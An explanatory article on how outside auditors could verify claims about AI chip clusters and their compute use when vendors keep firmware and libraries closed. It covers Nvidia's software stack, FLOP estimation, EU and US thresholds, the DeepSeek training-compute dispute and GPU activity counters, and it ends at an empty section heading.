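# Independent auditing of AI chips and cluster software when vendors withhold documentation

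## The parts of an AI cluster and what outsiders can read of them

An AI cluster is a set of servers, often thousands of them, whose chips work together on the same jobs. The main chips are accelerators, processors designed for the arithmetic of AI, of which Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. Companies use clusters to train AI models and then to run them for customers. Auditing a cluster means checking, from outside the company that runs it, a claim about which accelerators it contains, how much computing they did and for whom, and whether any of that computing went undeclared. The auditor might be a regulator, a treaty body or a private firm. Many proposals share the condition that the auditor should be able to confirm the claim without necessarily seeing the details of anyone's model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of auditing methods.

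Governments have begun to want such checks. In November 2026 the Trump administration moved to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips over the cloud. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to supply more information about where their chips are, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. They would supply it through Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence. An auditor who works from a vendor's tool depends on that vendor and on layers of code, only some of which outsiders can read.

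### Four parties and two kinds of secrecy

The vendor designs the accelerator or supplies the cluster's software. The operator runs the data centre and controls its machines. The customer, typically an AI developer renting time, runs jobs on those machines. The auditor checks claims about the hardware, software and jobs from outside. One company can have two of these roles. A developer with its own data centre is both operator and customer. Google is both vendor and operator, because it designs TPUs and runs most of them itself.

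Research papers tend to treat the operator and the customer as a single "prover", whose claims a "verifier" checks. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes how unequal their positions are. The prover controls the work, the numbers that go into it, their format, the clock speeds and what the machine does when idle. The verifier has a reading from a power meter it trusts and the prover's declaration of how much computing it did. In the scheme outlined in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the prover also declares, when it loads a job, whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model) and where in memory the model's weights and the training data will sit. Software on the cluster then certifies a log, which the verifier tests later.

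Vendors and operators keep different kinds of secrets from the auditor. Vendors withhold details of their products, such as how the firmware works and what exactly a counter counts, and that gap is the same for everyone who buys the chip. Operators keep their own work secret, including model weights, training data, methods and customer names. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a design study for verification hardware, Petrie and Aarne (2025) want developers to be able to prove claims about their computing without revealing how they build their models.

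Secrecy by vendors and secrecy by operators need largely different remedies. A vendor can publish the definition of a GPU counter without revealing anything about anyone's model. An operator willing to disclose everything it has still cannot provide firmware source code that Nvidia never gave it.

### From the chip to the scheduler

The table maps a cluster of Nvidia chips as things stood in late 2026, from the silicon upwards.

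| Layer | What it does | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Performs the arithmetic | Overviews, patents, some documentation of hardware interfaces |
| Firmware on the chip | Starts and manages the GPU | Signed binaries, no source |
| Driver, kernel part | Connects the operating system to the GPU | Source, since May 2022 |
| Driver, user-space part | Takes work from programs and passes it to the GPU | Binaries with a documented interface |
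| Mathematical libraries | Supply ready-made routines such as matrix multiplication | Binaries with documented functions |
| Monitoring libraries | Report identity, activity and faults | NVML: binary with a documented interface. DCGM: source for part |
| Links between chips | Let many GPUs work as one | Proprietary link; documentation of the identifiers that software sees |
| Server management controller | Manages the server separately from its operating system | Depends on the server maker |
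| Scheduler | Assigns jobs to machines and records them | Source, for Slurm and (since October 2026) Run:ai |

**The chip.** An Nvidia data-centre GPU consists mostly of streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic, with fast memory in the same package. A few small control processors sit beside them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, examines the H100's confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data and code from the operator. Three of the control processors do the security work: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and one that Nvidia calls SEC2. Nvidia's diagrams show all three with hardly any explanation of what they do.

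The team had to work out the functions indirectly. They added tracing code to the open parts of the driver, loaded modified libraries to observe the closed parts, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. Some basic questions remained, including which processor handles attestation (producing the chip's signed statement of its identity and firmware). Nvidia attributed this job to the FSP in a 2023 talk but to SEC2 in its patents. The team's evidence pointed to SEC2, but they could not establish the exact details. They add that the answer makes no difference to security, since users have to trust both processors anyway.

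Nvidia publishes some hardware documentation, mainly for people who write independent drivers. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary* called the company's help to these developers "pretty modest".

**Firmware.** The control processors run firmware, software that sits below the operating system. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the fixed order in which it starts on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations. The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, using code in read-only memory that nobody can change. The driver waits for the FSP, then sends it one message with the location of the next piece of firmware, a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts that piece, which authenticates and starts GSP-RM,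 the program that manages the GPU from then on. On older Ampere chips, the startup sequence ran through SEC2 and had more stages, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes.

Nvidia signs these firmware images, and Petrie and Aarne explain that a chip with secure boot runs only firmware that carries its manufacturer's signature. So the owner of an H100 cannot install its own firmware, and an auditor cannot build a version it has inspected and ask the operator to run it.

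According to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*, the GSP can take over initialisation and management tasks that the driver traditionally performed on the server's main processor, and it does so by default on every GPU from the Turing generation onwards. Nvidia ships the program that does this, GSP-RM, only as binaries. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reported that the binaries for three generations of RTX cards totalled 62 megabytes. An owner can query which version is running, and the result is a number such as "595.80".

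**The driver.** In May 2022, Nvidia published the source code of its kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system's kernel, under the MIT and GPL licences. In *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, Armstrong (2024) announced for the company that the open version would become the default. Blackwell and later chips work only with the open version, according to Nvidia's driver documentation, and confidential computing also requires it. The user-space part of the driver, which ordinary programs call, is the same with either version, and TechSpot reported at the time of the switch that it remains closed.

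The kernel release, which Gu and colleagues instrumented, was a real gain for outsiders, but it covers less of the GPU's management than one might expect. The open modules cannot drive GPUs older than Turing because, according to Nvidia, they depend on the GSP. In *Open Source?*, an anonymous comment on the Linux news site LWN, cypherpunks2 (2025) writes that the open module has most of the proprietary module's code, except for low-level management code that Nvidia has moved into the binary on the GSP. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Nvidia's own account of the GSP.

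**Mathematical libraries.** Programs run work on Nvidia's GPUs through the CUDA platform. CUDA includes libraries such as cuBLAS, which provides matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of an AI chip's time. Nvidia documents the functions that programmers call but, as TrendForce (2025) reported, keeps CUDA itself closed. An outsider can therefore know which multiplication a program requested without having the source code that decides how to carry it out.

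An auditor would probably start with the **monitoring libraries**, since they produce the readings. The base library is NVML, which also underlies the command-line tool nvidia-smi. Nvidia says it reports serial numbers, firmware versions, current utilisation and memory errors. Its interface is public, but the library itself is a binary. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) judged a newer set of NVML metrics, available on Hopper and later chips, well suited to monitoring. These metrics come from counters that run continuously, so they include short bursts of activity that occur between samples. But users cannot retrieve the raw counter values directly, and samples must be at least 100 milliseconds apart.

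Nvidia publishes the source code for the foundational parts of DCGM, a tool for monitoring and managing GPUs across a data centre, but keeps its diagnostics and tests proprietary. An older Nvidia guide, *Getting Started*, places DCGM on top of the driver, NVML and CUDA. Someone reading the DCGM source can therefore trace a utilisation figure down a few steps before reaching a component available only as a binary.

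**Links between chips.** Training a large model takes many GPUs that constantly exchange data, which Nvidia's chips do over a link called NVLink. In Nvidia's NVL72 systems, NVLink switches connect 18 trays of processors in a single rack. Nvidia's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers* describes two identifiers that locate each GPU in this network. The "cluster UUID" names the group of GPUs that NVLink connects, and the "clique ID" names a partition within that group. Nvidia's Mission Control software passes this layout to the scheduler, which can then place a job on well-connected chips. An auditor could use the same identifiers, if they are accurate, to tell which chips could have worked closely together.

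**The server management controller.** Each server also has a small separate computer, usually called the BMC, that lets staff manage the machine even when its operating system is down. Gu and colleagues list it as one way that someone who controls the server could reach the GPU's configuration from outside the operating system. Its firmware comes with the server, so what an outsider can read depends on the make. Some BMCs run OpenBMC, an open-source project, and others run proprietary code.

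**The scheduler** decides which job runs on which machines and records who ran what. Slurm, the most common scheduler in large scientific computing, is open source and manages over 65 per cent of the TOP500 list of supercomputers, according to Nvidia's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm*. One component does the scheduling, another does the accounting, and a third runs on every worker machine. Nvidia has bought SchedMD, the company that leads Slurm's development, and promises to keep the software open source and vendor-neutral. On 13 October 2026 Nvidia (2026) also released all of Run:ai, its own scheduling platform, as open source. The scheduler is therefore among the most readable layers of the cluster, but the operator installs it and can modify it.

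### AMD, Google and Huawei

AMD's kernel driver is part of the Linux source tree, so outsiders can read more of it than they could of Nvidia's before 2022. AMD's chips still need binary firmware, and Phoronix notes that the public collection of Linux firmware files covers AMD GPUs from a decade-old generation up to the Instinct accelerators sold for AI. Google owns most TPUs and keeps them in its own data centres, so an auditor faces Google's secrecy as both vendor and operator.

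Huawei has moved furthest toward openness in the past two years. In September 2025 Huawei's *Ascend* (2025) committed the company to "full open-source collaboration" on the software for its Ascend accelerators. *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025* (The Digital Insider, 2025) quoted a Huawei executive as saying that the compiler and the virtual instruction set would get open interfaces, while the rest of the CANN toolkit (Huawei's counterpart to CUDA) would be fully open. Huawei released the driver source in December 2025. Its repository, CANN (2025), includes code for device management, logging and performance profiling, the kind of code Nvidia keeps inside NVML. In August 2026 Huawei opened the intermediate representation its compiler builds on, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*. Forrester's *Huawei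 Connect 2025* reports that Huawei has also published the specification of its chip-to-chip link.

On the server side, Ascend now looks more readable than Nvidia's GPUs, but the repository's list of main directories shows no source code for the firmware that runs on the chip.

### Degrees of closure

"Closed" covers four different obstacles, and a component can present several at once.

- **Undocumented behaviour.** The vendor has not said what the component does. The division of labour between the FSP and SEC2 is an example. Experiments can fill some of the gap, slowly.
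- **A documented interface over closed code.** NVML is the standard case. The auditor knows what a reading should mean and cannot see how the library arrives at it.
- **Signed firmware that the owner cannot replace.** GSP-RM falls here. Anyone may download the file and study it, but the chip will refuse an altered copy.
- **Licence terms that limit analysis.** The file is to hand and the tools exist, but the contract restricts taking the program apart or publishing what one finds.

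How much an unreadable part matters depends on which evidence relies on it. Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a piece of evidence to be believable. For a utilisation figure that an operator reports from DCGM, this includes the counters in the chip, the firmware that manages the chip, the kernel module, NVML, DCGM and the operating system. A fault or deliberate falsification in any of these could make the figure wrong, and outsiders don't have the source code for several of them.

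Evidence from a machine can sometimes be trusted even when its lowest layers are closed. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) examines the server's main processor, on which Nvidia's confidential computing also depends. The paper concedes that the processor's lowest layers are closed and that outsiders cannot rebuild them, so users have to trust AMD or Intel. But it argues that this trust has limits. The processor's signing key depends on the firmware version, so a machine cannot misreport which version it runs, and a verifier can reject old ones. The closed code is also identical for every buyer, so an operator cannot tailor it to target one victim. These safeguards work well against a dishonest operator but do less for an auditor who doubts the vendor.

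### The argument from closed instruments

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices that rival states could use to check one another's use of AI chips. It argues that these devices would have to be "fully open source and auditable" before all parties could trust them. Applied to today's clusters, that standard can support a general argument against auditing them. In this argument, an audit is "independent" if it does not rely on the word of the operator or the vendor, and an "instrument" is anything the auditor takes a reading from, such as a counter, a log or a signed statement from a chip.

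1. An audit of compute use is independent only if the auditor can check its instruments.
2. Checking the instruments requires their documentation or their source code.
3. Vendors withhold both.

Therefore no independent audit of compute use is possible.

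## Claims about compute use and the arithmetic behind them

That conclusion covers every audit of "compute use", a phrase that includes claims of very different scope. An auditor might confirm the claim "This server holds eight H100s" by opening the server, even with no hope of checking the claim "Our company trained no other large model this year". Sorting the claims first makes it easier to work out what evidence each one needs.

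### Six kinds of claim

| Kind | Example | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | These 10,000 chips are H100s with the listed serial numbers | Some of them are dummies or other models |
| Location | They are in this building in Malaysia | The operator moved some after the last visit |
| Quantity | They did 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days | They ran more efficiently than the operator admits |
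| Customer | One company from Singapore rented them | The tenant passed its access on to someone else |
| Purpose | The tenant ran a finished model for its users | It was training a new one |
| Completeness | Neither company did any other large AI job | A second cluster exists |

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, use a coarser version of this scheme. They group checks on exported chips by whether they concern the chips' location, users or purpose, and rate how effective each check is likely to be. They rate three of the six location checks "high", including on-site inspection. Both user checks are rated "medium", and the two purpose checks are rated "low" and "medium". This pattern is to be expected, since people can inspect a chip in person but can't see what it is used for by looking at it.

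Even in-person inspections can be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In Avellar and Grunewald's account of the alleged scheme, non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers replaced equipment that had already left. An inspector who only read the stickers would have wrongly confirmed that the original equipment was still there. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test that the equipment works and to check the stickers for tampering.

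A small change of wording can also change the kind of claim being made. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips exempts computing for "commercial recommender systems", such as the tools that suggest products in online shops, but only if the system is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Changing "We run a recommender" to "We run only a recommender" turns a claim about purpose into one that is also about completeness, which takes far more evidence to support.

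### Why completeness is the hardest

To confirm that a company trained a certain model on 10,000 H100s, an auditor needs good evidence about those chips. Confirming that the company trained nothing else requires accounting for every other chip it could have used over the whole period.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues split this task into four subgoals:

- **1.A:** The declared work was as declared. The operator really did train the model, or run it, in the way it says.
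- **1.B:** The declared work had the properties that the rules require. For example, the model passed a safety test.
- **2.A:** The known clusters did no large undeclared work.
- **2.B:** No undeclared large clusters exist.

For the first pair, the auditor can examine a declared model, its data and its code, though the operator may insist on a confidential procedure. For 2.A, the auditor has to show that the declared work used nearly all of the chips' time, leaving too little for any other large workload. For 2.B, there may be nothing to examine. The missing cluster could be a separate building, a closed-off part of a data centre that the auditor already visits, or a large number of chips scattered over many sites.

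The subgoals also depend on one another. A dishonest operator will cheat wherever the auditor is least likely to notice, so Baker and colleagues treat the whole scheme as only as strong as its weakest subgoal. Excellent accounting inside the declared data centres is of little use if a second data centre is easy to hide. An operator can also split a large violation into two small ones, with half in a known cluster and half in a hidden one. To address this, they suggest setting the limit for each subgoal at perhaps half of the overall limit.

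To find hidden clusters, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, but few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors have a narrow supply chain to watch. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, and groups of around 5,000 chips could work together on one large run. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

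An audit doesn't need to solve 2.B if its only purpose is to determine whether a particular cluster trained a particular model. But laws and treaties often set upper limits, and a claim to have stayed within an upper limit is always a completeness claim.

### Two ways to estimate quantity

The first estimate starts from the hardware:

**FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds**

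Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the job achieves. Take 10,000 H100s that train a model for 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation. An H100's peak is about 990 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. Sixty days are 5,184,000 seconds. So:

10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

The second estimate starts from the model:

**FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

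Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards, called the backward pass, takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4. A model with 200 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13), or again about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula is approximate because it leaves out some work that grows with the length of the texts. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the parameter count includes only the active ones.

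The two estimates draw on different facts, often held by different companies. The operator knows how many chips ran and for how long, and the developer knows the size of the model and the amount of data. An auditor with both sets of figures can calculate utilisation. If the answer is 3 per cent or 120 per cent, something in the declarations is wrong.

Utilisation is the weak term in the hardware formula. Chips can be counted, in principle, and clocks are reliable. The peak rate comes from the vendor, but an auditor who doubts it can compare the chip with a known one. Utilisation depends on the job, the hardware and the skill of the engineers, and Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent across all kinds of work. For training, they say, about 50 per cent is already common. (How far an auditor can read it from the chip itself is a matter for the next section.)

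Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk, unless its developer successfully argues otherwise, once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Here is how the example fares against that threshold, along with a run of half the length:

| Utilisation | 10,000 H100s for 60 days | 10,000 H100s for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 × 10^25 | 0.6 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^25 |
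| 50% | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The 60-day run is over the threshold in every row, and would be at any utilisation above 19.5 per cent. An auditor who has established the number of chips and days therefore has little need to know the utilisation. For the 30-day run, the legal answer depends on whether utilisation was above or below 39 per cent.

### What a wrong utilisation figure can hide

Utilisation also matters for subgoal 2.A. Suppose the operator of the 10,000 H100s has listed every chip and declares a genuine model, trained in one run of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. It says the run took the full 60 days because its engineers achieved only 25 per cent utilisation. If they actually achieved 50 per cent, the run took 30 days. The chips were then free for another 30 days, long enough for a secret run of the same size, which would also exceed the EU threshold.

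Baker and colleagues therefore have the auditor assume that the chips ran efficiently. In one of their methods, the auditor divides the declared operations by the number a chip could do in an hour at a high but realistic utilisation. This gives the number of chip-hours the declared work would need, and the operator has to explain any others.

This is hard on honest operators. In the original example, the cluster was busy for 14.4 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. An auditor who assumes 50 per cent will account for only 11.5 million of those hours, and the other 2.9 million will look suspicious even though the work was honest. The proposed remedies are to assume only the utilisation that is achievable in practice and to help slower operators speed up, perhaps with compensation. Rival governments may be reluctant to accept engineering help from each other's inspectors, or to provide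 it. Baker and colleagues admit that this help would amount to technology transfer, though they think the gains in efficiency would be limited.

### Recomputation

Even with perfect instruments, the two formulas can give different answers for the same run. During training, the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Keeping all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed, which means the chip does those operations twice.

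Suppose a developer declares 10^25 FLOP, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. Repeating the entire forward pass would explain only part of the gap, because it adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6, which is a third more. A ratio of 1.5 therefore implies that the chips repeated other work too. The declaration could still be honest if the developer counted only the operations that training required and left out the repeated ones.

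Engineers distinguish model FLOP, which include each necessary operation once, from hardware FLOP, which also include repeated operations. Each has its own utilisation figure. The hardware formula gives model FLOP when used with model utilisation, and the larger hardware FLOP count when used with hardware utilisation. If a developer declares "40 per cent" without specifying which utilisation it means, the resulting count is uncertain by the amount of recomputation.

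An operator whose chips did 50% more operations than it declared could attribute the excess to recomputation when it had actually run a second job. To limit this, an agreement could cap the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP. A cap of 1 would forbid recomputation altogether, which Baker and colleagues warn would make training substantially less efficient. When an operator only runs a finished model, the two counts are normally equal, so it can't use recomputation as an excuse.

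### The European Commission's method

In July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission told developers how to estimate training compute for the AI Act. They may use the hardware formula or count operations from the model's architecture, for which the Commission gives the approximation 6 × parameters × tokens. The total has to include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run. The Commission expects developers to make a first estimate before the main run begins, because they have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it.

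A developer may choose its method of estimating compute use as long as, in its best judgement, the true figure is within 30 per cent of the one it reports.

The 30 per cent tolerance is tighter than it may sound. If an outsider knows only that utilisation was between 25 and 50 per cent, the best single estimate is 37.5 per cent, and the true figure could differ from that by a third. This is just outside the tolerance, so the developer has to measure utilisation to meet the standard. Near the legal threshold, though, even an error within the tolerance can matter. A developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. An auditor who found this gap would have shown that the model was over the threshold, but not that the developer had been dishonest.

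### Total processing performance and the US threshold

The US rule instead sets its threshold in "aggregate TPP". According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it took effect on 19 November 2026. Among other things, the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

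TPP stands for total processing performance. It is twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100, the conversion goes like this:

1. At 16 bits, the chip can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second.
2. Each one is a multiplication and an addition, so doubling gives about 990 trillion operations per second.
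3. Multiplying by 16 bits gives a TPP of 15,832 (from the unrounded rate).
4. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758.

So it takes 758 H100s, or roughly 750, to exceed the threshold. BIS publishes no such conversion, and the TPP figure is an estimate from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). By the same method, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 223 B300s exceed the threshold. Multiplying by the number of bits makes TPP comparable across number formats. An H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but each operation counts half as much, so its TPP stays the same.

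TPP measures capacity and has no term for time or utilisation, so a customer who rents 758 H100s for an afternoon has the same aggregate TPP as one who runs them at full load for a year. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would need about 386 days to do 10^25 FLOP. The US and EU thresholds therefore apply to different quantities, and a company can easily be over one and far below the other.

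An auditor can work out capacity from an inventory and a specification sheet, without estimating utilisation. It is harder to establish which companies have access, who owns their parents, and which sites to count together, since the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share work as a single system. The threshold is also low. National Law Review notes that it is less than half of what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 allowed each customer per year without a licence. It is also below the scale Baker and colleagues had in mind, thousands of chips over several months, and they warn that smaller uses might not stand out from statistical noise.

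BIS now reads an older US control as covering remote access too. WilmerHale explains that the control applies when a restricted company is a data centre's only remote user or its main one, meaning that it takes more than 50 per cent of the "total compute". It is unclear from that phrase alone whether the 50 per cent refers to chips rented or work done. A tenant with 45 per cent of the chips does over 60 per cent of the work if its chips run at 50 per cent utilisation and the other tenants' chips run at 25 per cent.

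### DeepSeek's training compute

The best-known public dispute over a compute-use claim concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 said full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the report calculated a cost of about $5.6 million, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments.

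Many people read the figure as DeepSeek's cost of reaching the frontier, and critics mostly disputed that reading. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which US rules barred it from buying. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, also estimated around 50,000 chips of that generation, but thought they included models made for legal sale in China. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, some of the computing behind V3 was done on someone else's chips and isn't included in any count of GPU-hours.

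DeepSeek had made a quantity claim, one of the six kinds, about one training run. Wang and SemiAnalysis were talking about what else the company owned, so their claims and DeepSeek's could both be right.

An outsider can test the quantity claim for consistency. DeepSeek published the model, so anyone can confirm that it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The company reported 14.8 trillion training tokens. The second formula therefore gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the H100's peak 16-bit rate, 2.788 million chip-hours would yield at most 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 33 per cent. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and utilisation measured against that peak is about 17 per cent. A competent team could plausibly achieve either figure.

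The reported figures are consistent with each other, which is some evidence for them, because an invented figure could easily have implied an impossible utilisation. But the token count and the GPU-hours both come from DeepSeek, and a careful liar would have made them agree. Outsiders can't directly count the training tokens from the published model, but they can calculate how many it would have taken to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With 37 billion active parameters, the main run would have needed about 45 trillion tokens, three times the number reported.

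The dispute over DeepSeek's other hardware has continued. In June 2025, Reuters quoted a senior US official as saying that the company had obtained large numbers of H100s despite the export controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In September 2025, DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* on R1, a reasoning model built on V3, reported that the additional training cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek also acknowledged owning older A100 chips and using them for preparatory experiments. The quantity claim for V3 has held up as plausible, but the claims about what else DeepSeek had and did remain unsettled in public. A full chip inventory and job logs showing what ran on the chips and when would help settle them, but DeepSeek does not appear to have shown either to an outside auditor.

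## Chip counters and scheduler logs as audit evidence

Most large clusters already keep continuous readings from their chips and the kind of job logs that might settle the dispute over DeepSeek. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024), which drew on six interviews with cloud companies, found that such companies often collect this data to tune their services. An auditor who asks for records can therefore expect to get some. But the operator compiles them, and the vendor designed the instruments that produce the chip readings and has only partly documented them.

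### From a sensor to a report

An Nvidia GPU's power reading starts on the circuit board, where current flows through small resistors and a monitoring chip measures the voltage across them to determine the current. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, took several cards apart and found these components on models from the Kepler generation onwards. Firmware then converts the measurement to watts and averages it over some period. The driver passes the figure to the monitoring library NVML, which provides it to any program that requests it, such as nvidia-smi or DCGM. A database stores the readings from all the servers, and someone on the operator's staff turns them into a report.

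| Step | Supplier | Who could misstate the reading, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Vendor or board maker | Resistors vary from card to card. The operator could also solder a bypass across them |
| Firmware | Nvidia | Nvidia could process the measurement badly or describe it wrongly. The operator can't replace signed firmware |
| Kernel driver | Nvidia, open source | The operator could build a version that changes the numbers |
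| NVML | Nvidia, binary | The operator could put a substitute library in its place |
| DCGM and database | Nvidia and others | The operator could leave out servers or edit stored readings |
| Report | Operator | The operator could write whatever it likes |

None of these tricks is unusual. Computer enthusiasts already bypass the resistors so that a card measures less power than it uses and can therefore exceed its permitted limit. Gu and colleagues modified the driver and substituted libraries in their study of the H100. A dishonest operator would probably edit the database instead, because that is much easier.

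Activity counters are reported through almost the same path as power readings, but they originate in the chip itself, which counts clock cycles instead of measuring a current. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that the monitoring library for AMD's accelerators is called ROCm SMI.

### What "GPU utilisation" counts

Most monitoring screens show a reading called "GPU utilisation", which NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines as the percentage of the last sample period in which at least one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU, not the operating system's kernel) was running on the GPU. This is different from the utilisation in the formula for FLOP. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second, depending on the product.

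On an H100, which has 132 streaming multiprocessors, a trivial kernel that keeps only one of them busy will produce the same 100 per cent utilization reading as a well-tuned training run. An operator could therefore make idle chips look busy with a few lines of code, perhaps to account for hours it plans to use for something else. A reading of zero is more informative because, if genuine, it means nothing was running.

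DCGM offers better counters. "SM activity" is the average share of the multiprocessors that had any work at all. "Tensor pipe activity" comes closer still. It is the share of clock cycles in which the chip's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, were executing instructions. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, combine it with the clock speed:

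**utilisation ≈ tensor pipe activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)**

An auditor needs the clock speed because the chip slows down when it gets hot or reaches its power limit. It still does as much arithmetic per cycle, but runs fewer cycles per second. If an H100's tensor cores are active in 45 per cent of cycles and the clock averages 1,600 MHz, utilisation is 0.45 × 1,600 ÷ 1,830, or about 39 per cent.

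An auditor could easily divide by the wrong clock speed. The published maximum for the H100's multiprocessors is 1,980 MHz, but its tensor cores reach only 1,830 MHz for the number formats common in AI. Dividing by 1,980 would give 36 per cent. For 10,000 H100s running for 30 days, that error is enough to move the estimate of a training run's compute from just above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold to below it.

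Pedersen and colleagues, who all work for Nvidia, tested the method on 500 random matrix multiplications for each combination of chip and number format. The uncorrected estimate was usually one or two percentage points too high, because GPUs process matrices in tiles of fixed size, fill any incomplete tile with zeros, and multiply the zeros too. After correcting for this, the team got within two points of the true figure in at least 99 per cent of the H100 tests. An auditor could rarely make the same correction, because it requires knowing the exact size of each multiplication, which would reveal something about the model.

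Results from real jobs were less consistent. The team compared the counters with the utilisation that the training software reported for 608 jobs, each using between 8 and 5,888 H100s. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0 and 25.1 per cent, but the two figures for each job differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, and their correlation was 0.53. The abstract reports a correlation of 0.78 for the 608 jobs, but that figure excludes 82 jobs whose software had miscounted operations.

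In one of those miscounts, the training software reported 54 per cent utilisation for a job on 288 GPUs, which made it look like one of the best on the cluster, while the counters showed 26 per cent. The software had assumed that parts of the model handled vectors of 2,048 numbers, but they handled 512. Fixing the error lowered the software's figure to 18 per cent. The engineers had no reason to deceive anyone, yet their original figure was almost three times the corrected one. An auditor who relied on a developer's declared utilisation could make the same error.

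The average of 25 per cent is also a problem for auditors who follow Baker and colleagues in assuming that declared work ran efficiently. If they assumed 50 per cent on a cluster like this one, they would be unable to explain about half of an honest operator's busy hours.

Even perfect counters would give an auditor incomplete evidence. Tensor pipe activity doesn't depend on the number format, so 40 per cent utilisation on an H100 means about 396 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 791 trillion with 8-bit ones, and the auditor has to learn the format from another source. The counters also include recomputation, so they measure hardware FLOP rather than model FLOP. They miss work done outside the tensor cores, so someone could hide a training run there, but it would be very slow. Matrix multiplications make up 99.8 per cent of the operations in a typical layer of a language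 model, and the H100's other arithmetic units have about a sixteenth of the tensor cores' throughput per cycle.

### The built-in power sensor

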